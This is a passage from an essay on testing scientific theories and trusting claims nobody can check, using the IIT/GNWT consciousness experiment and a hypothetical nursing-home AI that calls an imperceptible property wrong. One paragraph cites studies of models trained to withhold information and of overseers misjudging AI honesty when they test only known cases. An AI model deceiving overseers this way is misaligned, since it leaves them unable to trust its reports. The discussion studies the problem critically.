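| What happens while a picture stays in view? | The back stays active throughout | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active; the front responded when the picture appeared but not when it disappeared |
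| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The front and the areas that recognise faces or objects, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

Using electrode recordings from the back of the brain, a program distinguished with more than 95 per cent accuracy whether a person was looking at a face or an object. With recordings from the prefrontal cortex, its accuracy was about 70 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Of the 657 electrodes at the back, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture did. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the pair of responses that GNWT had predicted. The researchers don't think their methods were too insensitive to detect this pattern, because they found it in ten electrodes in visual areas.

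Ferrante and colleagues conclude that the results challenge both theories and decline to name a winner. The most serious problem for IIT was the missing synchrony, and for GNWT it was the missing response when the picture disappeared. Besides the agreed measure of synchrony, they tried an exploratory one, which found brief links between the front of the brain and the recognition areas, as GNWT had predicted.

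IIT's supporters replied that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, or that the study had too few electrodes in the right place to detect it. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for this prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. This defence was reasonable, but it let them keep their theory and give up an auxiliary assumption instead. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, where denser recordings may help settle the question.

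### Did the experiment test the theory or something attached to it?

In September 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They praised the experiment's execution but said it had tested only predictions particular to a few theorists, which were "not really logically related to the core ideas of IIT" (quoted in Daily Nous, *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, 2023). They thought confirming these predictions would have given no reason to believe the theory as a whole, including its implication that an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious.

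The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who did his doctorate with Tononi but has also published criticisms of IIT, defended the theory in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*. He says the predictions are obviously related to the theory. He thinks the real problem is that many other theories could have made the same predictions, which is as true of GNWT as of IIT. He adds that a strange implication doesn't make a theory unscientific, and that under IIT a grid of logic gates would have at most a bare awareness of space.

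In 2025, the critics explained their objections at greater length in *Nature Neuroscience*, and Tononi's side replied that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact", according to The New York Times (2025). In that reply, *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues say that IIT explains consciousness in "objective, testable terms". Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, examine the charge of pseudoscience and try to draw some positive lessons from the dispute.

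Ferrante and colleagues concede part of the critics' point. They say each theory has a mathematical or computational core, which is difficult to test directly, and a proposal about where in the brain to find it, which their experiment could test. If the results contradict the proposal, a theorist can change it and keep the core.

So the predictions were connected with IIT's core, but some only loosely. Some rival theories may also predict that the back of the brain stays active, so passing that test was weak evidence for IIT, much as Farr's cholera law was weak evidence for bad air. The prediction about synchrony was more distinctive of IIT. The critics' complaint therefore applies more to the predictions that were confirmed than to the one that failed. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* also notes that several theories share some predictions, and argues that we can learn more from the study about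 the measurements than about the theories.

The logic gates raise the problem of irrelevant conjunction again. IIT combines a claim about human brains with the further claim that the same mathematics holds for everything else. If the first claim is true, adding the second doesn't make any recording from a human brain more probable. Data from human brains can therefore never make the whole theory more probable than the second claim would be if we were certain of the first. People who like IIT because one simple principle covers every case may think that probability is high, while critics of IIT think it is very low, and recordings from more patients won't settle the disagreement.

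For some systems, testing behaviour wouldn't help either. Hoel describes an argument in which someone replaces a complicated network with a simpler kind that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. The first network can have a lot of integrated information and the second very little, so they differ in consciousness according to IIT, but their behaviour couldn't show whether that is correct. He and the mathematician Johannes Kleiner argued that every current theory of consciousness they knew of has some version of this problem.

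The moral step is easier for consciousness than for K. Few people would deny that it matters whether a patient who can't speak or move is in pain, so P(M|D) is high and the hard part is establishing D. With K and a harmless effect, 20 good predictions could make D nearly certain and still leave the probability of M at 27 per cent.

Consciousness researchers also have some clear cases to start from, while the nursing home has none for K. The Cogitate team used a surprise memory test in a separate experiment to confirm that people had consciously seen the pictures, including the ones that didn't matter for their task.

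## Can success on testable claims earn trust in untestable ones?

Even if the AI's forecasts about K keep coming true, its claim that K in itself wrongs the residents is still untested, because that claim implies nothing about how the residents will sleep. The staff could accept it on trust, as people often do when an adviser who has been right before tells them something they can't check. Philosophers have asked when this is reasonable, and many think moral experts are much harder to identify than experts in medicine or astronomy.

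### Statements that become checkable later

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman thinks ordinary people can sometimes identify an expert by her track record. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Most people today could only guess whether it is true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to check by looking up.

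Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* for people who are in no position to judge it and *exoteric* for people who are. The statement about the eclipse is esoteric now and will be exoteric in 2130. If an astronomer's statements of this kind keep proving true, other people can infer that she has a source of knowledge they lack, even if they never learn what it is.

Luck rarely explains such a record, because many of the questions have a huge number of possible answers. A doctor, for example, has to choose one medicine out of tens of thousands. Once people have verified a few experts this way, they can also give some trust to those the experts have trained or recommended.

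The AI's forecasts about sleep become checkable in the same way. Nobody can tell on Monday whether Mrs Hill will wake more often that week, but a week later the sensors will have recorded how often she woke. No observation at any time could show whether K in itself wrongs her.

Moral opinions change over time, but later agreement with a moral opinion does not confirm it in the way that an observation can confirm a prediction. If someone told a slave trader in 1700 that his trade was wrong, nearly everyone today would agree with the critic. They have to use their own moral judgment to do so, whereas people in Santa Fe will not need astronomy to see the sky go dark. If later generations come to share the AI's opinion of K, their agreement will be evidence for it only if they have reached it by judging well.

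### Who can recognise a moral expert?

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* compares two people who take someone else's word. Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because Sarah, a geography expert, told him, and nobody would find this odd. John believes that eating meat is permissible only because Stephanie told him, which seems suspicious. *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (McGrath 2011) presents a puzzle of this kind for people who think there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. If such facts exist, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and the rest should be able to learn from those people.

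Not all moral advice seems suspicious. If John wants to give to the charity that saves the most lives per dollar, he can ask Stephanie which one that is. He is relying on her knowledge of charities to apply his own moral principle. In what McGrath calls *pure* moral deference, the adviser has no extra information and is no less tired or biased than the person asking. That person accepts her moral opinion only because he thinks her moral judgment is better.

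Staff who avoid K because it distresses the residents supply the moral premise themselves, as John does when he asks about charities. If they avoid K because the AI says it is wrong in itself, they are relying on the AI's moral judgment as well as its ability to detect K.

McGrath sees nothing wrong in principle with pure moral deference but thinks it is especially hard to identify the people who deserve it, as Pierson and Gibert explain in *Sarah McGrath*, a podcast interview. She argues that moral expertise lacks an *independent check*, a way to tell whether an adviser is right without relying on the adviser's judgment or on the judgment under test. People can check a forecast of rain by going outside, but they seem able to check a moral adviser's claims only against more moral judgments.

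The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls a related difficulty the *credentials problem*. A person can tell whether an adviser has answered a hard moral question correctly only if they can answer it themselves, in which case they don't need the adviser.

Watson and Guidry-Grimes, in *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, reply that medicine has the same problem. They write that nobody thinks a doctor's exam results are a strong guide to competence, and that records of success are hard to find even in internal medicine. They regard the problem as serious but don't think it is a reason to dismiss the ethicists who advise hospitals. The comparison has limits, though, because doctors and patients usually agree about what counts as getting better.

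Recognising a correct answer can also be easier than finding one. Many people could check a completed sudoku that they could not have solved. A nurse who would never have thought of a moral argument might likewise see that it is sound once somebody explains it. This is a good answer to Cholbi when an adviser can give reasons that people understand, but the AI can't explain K.

### Do better lives show that the advice was right?

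Another reply is that people's lives can provide the independent check. If someone follows an adviser's advice and her life goes noticeably better, while nothing else important changes, that suggests the advice was right. If this happens in a high proportion of cases, the best explanation may be that the adviser has moral knowledge. The people judging the results need some moral beliefs of their own, such as that misery is bad. But they can hold such elementary beliefs and still need the adviser for harder questions, just as people who can see an eclipse still need an astronomer to predict one.

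This kind of check works for some advice. Suppose a man's mother has dementia and keeps asking where her husband is. Whenever he tells her that her husband is dead, she grieves as if hearing it for the first time. An adviser suggests that he talk about his father's life instead, and when he does, she becomes much calmer. Most people would take this as a sign that the advice was good. But a critic who thinks the man owes his mother the truth may have expected her to become calmer, so the result gives the critic little reason to reconsider.

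The check can also give the wrong answer when good advice requires a sacrifice. Suppose a nurse asks whether to report a friend who has been stealing patients' painkillers, and an adviser tells her to report him. She does, and she loses the friendship and becomes unpopular on the ward. Her life has got worse, though most people would say the advice was right. An adviser who told her to keep quiet might have had a better record.

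The judges could consider how the patients fare as well as how the nurse does. That solves the problem here, because the patients' need for pain relief clearly matters more than her popularity. It helps less when a woman asks whether she should give up her career to care for her father. To score the advice, the judges would have to decide how much of her future she should give up for his comfort, which is the question she asked the adviser.

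Other effects arrive too late to help people check the advice. If a government asks how much it should spend now to protect people from nuclear waste in 300 years, nobody involved will live to see whether the advice was good. By then, so much else will have changed that people might not be able to tell what difference the advice made. The eclipse of 2130 is also a long way off, but astronomers can build a record by predicting earlier eclipses. A moral adviser could build a record on decisions with quick results, but people would still have to assume that she was equally good at weighing the interests of future generations.

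Watson and Guidry-Grimes describe a similar difficulty in hospitals. They borrow the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between a *kind* learning environment, where feedback is quick and closely related to skill, and a *wicked* one, where it is missing or misleading. Surgeons can usually tell whether they have fixed a problem, but policymakers rarely know whether a policy worked, because many other things affect the result. Watson and Guidry-Grimes think clinical ethics is more like policymaking. They warn ethicists not to rely on satisfaction reports, and say measures such as length of hospital stay can mislead.

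They recommend regularly collecting feedback from people well placed to give it, without favouring the cases that went well. The nursing home could collect it from relatives and nurses, but if K wrongs the residents without affecting them, there may be nothing for anyone to report.

### Can other signs of expertise help?

Goldman lists four other things people can consider when experts disagree: how well each one argues, whether other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them, and whether each one has a stake in the answer. None of these solves the problem of identifying moral experts.

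Goldman suggests that if one expert answers every objection and her rival can't answer the ones she raises, she probably knows more, even if the audience can't assess the answers. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that well-prepared debaters will look better than genuine experts who aren't skilled at debate. This is a particular concern with language models, which can defend a moral verdict fluently and then reverse it when somebody rewords the question.

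Agreement among advisers helps only if they could have caught one another's mistakes, and copies of one AI probably couldn't. Credentials can identify moral experts only if someone already knows which people have enough moral expertise to award them.

Conflicts of interest are often easier to notice. Goldman cites research finding that 38 per cent of studies of new cancer drugs sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. In ethics, however, people can disagree about what counts as a bias. A woman who thinks she owes more to her own child than to a stranger's may be biased or may be right, and we can't tell which without first deciding what parents owe their children.

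People who study ethics can still help a hospital committee by clarifying a question or pointing out a bad argument. The committee can follow the reasoning itself, so it doesn't need to treat them as authorities on what is right.

Levy doubts that laypeople can apply Goldman's criteria even to scientists when a dispute persists. For instance, to judge how much weight to give agreement among many climate scientists, a person needs to know how far scientists in that field should rely on one another, and learning this takes expertise.

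He thinks track records are also hard to interpret. If a mechanic replaces a car's brake pads and the new ones work well, the driver has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. During the Covid pandemic, experts disagreed about whether lockdowns had succeeded, partly because the harm from lockdowns was hard to measure. They also disagreed about whose expertise was relevant.

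The AI's record is like the mechanic's. Accurate forecasts would show that it can predict how K affects the residents' sleep, but not that the staff ought to replace the routines with K.

Levy accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's and can gain knowledge that way. But he thinks people can only use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, so the criteria work well only for people who already trust the right sources. The staff can start from the bedside sensors when they judge the forecasts, but they have no comparable starting point for wrongs that nobody can perceive.

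### What thirty successes show

Suppose the testers check 30 of the AI's claims and find that all of them are true. If the AI had an error rate of 10 per cent and its errors were independent, the chance of this would be 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. For any error rate *e*, the chance is:

(1 − *e*)^30

This equals 5 per cent when *e* is about 0.095. Thirty successes without a failure are therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A higher error rate is still possible, but it would produce a perfect score less than one time in 20.

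The AI would need about 300 successes in a row to bring the limit down to 1 per cent. One failure among the original 30 would raise the limit to about 15 per cent.

These limits apply only to the population of claims that the testers sampled. If an inspector checks 30 random bolts from one of a factory's two machines, she learns nothing directly about bolts from the other.

Suppose the AI has made 1,000 claims about the nursing home, 600 that people can test and 400 that they can't. If the testers choose 30 of the 600 at random and all are true, they can apply the 10 per cent limit to the 600. But they could not have chosen any of the other 400, so all of those could be false and the AI would still have scored 30 out of 30.

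The staff would face the same problem if they tested the AI on moral questions with obvious answers, such as whether a carer may steal a resident's ring. The test would be worthwhile, because an AI that failed it would clearly be a bad moral adviser. But easy questions are not a random sample of hard ones, and an AI could learn the accepted answers from what people have written.

Bayes' rule also shows why a longer record may not help. Suppose the staff begin with three possibilities:

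| What the AI is like | Probability before the test | Probability after 30 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable on all its claims | 50% | 62.5% |
| Reliable only on claims people can test | 30% | 37.5% |
| Right half the time on everything | 20% | Almost 0 |

An AI that was right half the time would get 30 out of 30 about once in a billion tries, so a perfect score practically rules out that kind. The other two kinds of AI would be equally likely to get a perfect score, so their odds stay at 5 to 3. The staff's confidence that the AI is reliable on untestable claims rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent, but another 30,000 successes would hardly raise it further.

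### When does reliability carry over?

To change the odds of 5 to 3, the staff need some reason to think the AI reaches its testable and untestable claims by the same reliable method. People sometimes have such a reason. For example, if they read a distant ship's name through a telescope and see the same name when the ship docks, they have some reason to trust what the telescope shows of the Moon. They can't visit the Moon to check, but they know the lenses bend light from the Moon in the same way as light from the ship.

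The AI's forecasts and moral claims may have much less in common. Its developers can correct a bad forecast by comparing it with what happened. If the AI is wrong about what matters in itself, they can correct it only by relying on somebody's moral judgment, and no human can judge K.

Recent research gives some reasons for caution. The 2026 proof by Friedl and colleagues leaves open the possibility that an AI trained on correct feedback will still mislead people about questions they would get wrong. An overseer who tested the models of Finke and colleagues (2026) only on software flaws he knew about could badly misjudge the models' honesty. Reliability does not always carry over even between similar tasks. AI forecasters have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the consistency gains Paleka and colleagues achieved in 2025 did not reliably extend to other checks.

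These results don't show how often an ordinary AI is wrong about things that people can't check. The proof is about what training can guarantee, Finke and colleagues deliberately taught their models to withhold information, and researchers could check the forecasters' answers.

Nobody can directly measure an AI's accuracy on questions that no human can check, but researchers can test it on questions that its supervisors cannot check and other people can. For example, nurses could supervise an AI that answers medical questions, some of which only specialists can judge. The nurses would correct the answers they could judge, and specialists would then mark the rest. If the AI did equally well on both sets, that would be evidence that its reliability had carried over from the questions the nurses could judge to those they could not. But the specialists could judge all the answers, so the experiment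 would not include any questions that no human can check.

Some philosophers think that a good enough record justifies almost complete deference. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes their *track-record argument*: when an adviser is reliably more accurate than you, you will be right most often by replacing your own opinion with the adviser's. Suppose an AI answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a nurse answers 70 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right about 89 per cent of the time, so the nurse would usually be wrong to overrule it.

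Lange thinks this goes too far, partly because a record of success can make an AI seem infallible. He argues that people should usually give a well-tested AI's answer great weight, but keep their own reasons as well. They should withhold or reconsider their trust if:

- the question is outside the domain in which people have validated the AI;
- the AI shows systematic bias or keeps making the same errors;
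- an equally reliable authority disagrees;
- they have independent evidence that the AI probably did not consider.

Under this rule, the staff should not defer to the AI about whether K is wrong in itself, because nobody has validated the AI on claims of that kind. But the AI's developer could reply that the relevant domain is dementia care, where the AI has an excellent record. Levy's objection applies here too, since it can take expertise to know which questions a record is relevant to.

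The staff can at least ask how anyone would have found out if the AI had been wrong. If a forecast about sleep had been wrong, they would have seen the error in the sensor records. For the claim that K is wrong in itself, the developer would have to describe some other check, and citing accurate forecasts would not be enough.

### Claims that people later come to understand

The best available substitute may be a record of moral claims that people could not follow at first but later understood. AlphaZero's chess ideas are a non-moral example, since grandmasters learned to use some of them after studying its solutions.

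To build such a record, the AI would first list distinctions that people can't yet draw. It would say which half matter morally and which don't, and the testers would keep these verdicts secret. People would then try to learn the distinctions from examples, new words or better instruments. Whenever they learned one, they would decide for themselves whether it mattered morally, and the testers would compare their verdict with the AI's.

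Suppose the list has 40 distinctions. After several years, people have learned 24 of them and agree with the AI about 22. If each agreement had a 50% chance of happening, independently of the others, the probability of at least 22 agreements would be about 1 in 56,000. The staff would have good evidence that the AI could anticipate what people would think once they understood more.

But the 24 distinctions are not a random sample of the 40, because they are the ones people could learn. If the AI is right that no human can grasp K, then K belongs with the other 16. The AI could be wrong about all 16, and it would then have been right about only 22 of the 40, or 55 per cent. The chess study had a similar problem, because it taught only concepts selected for teachability.

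The record would also be biased if people treated agreement as proof of understanding, because the AI's supporters could then leave out its failures by saying that anyone who disagreed had not understood the distinction yet. To prevent this, the testers could count a person as having learned a distinction when she can sort new, disguised cases the same way the AI does, even if she thinks the distinction doesn't matter.

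Even a fair track record would depend on people's moral judgment of which answers the AI got right. It could show that the AI had reached some conclusions before people did, but it couldn't show that those conclusions were right, or that the AI could be trusted on questions where people would never come to agree with it.

The testers could learn a little more by recording how long people took to learn each distinction. If people agreed with the AI about 95 per cent of the distinctions they learned in a week but only 60 per cent of those that took a year, the staff would have a reason to doubt its claim about K. If agreement stayed at 95 per cent however long the learning took, they would have some reason to trust it. But they would still be extrapolating, because a distinction that takes a year to learn may have more in common with one that takes a week than with one that no human can grasp.
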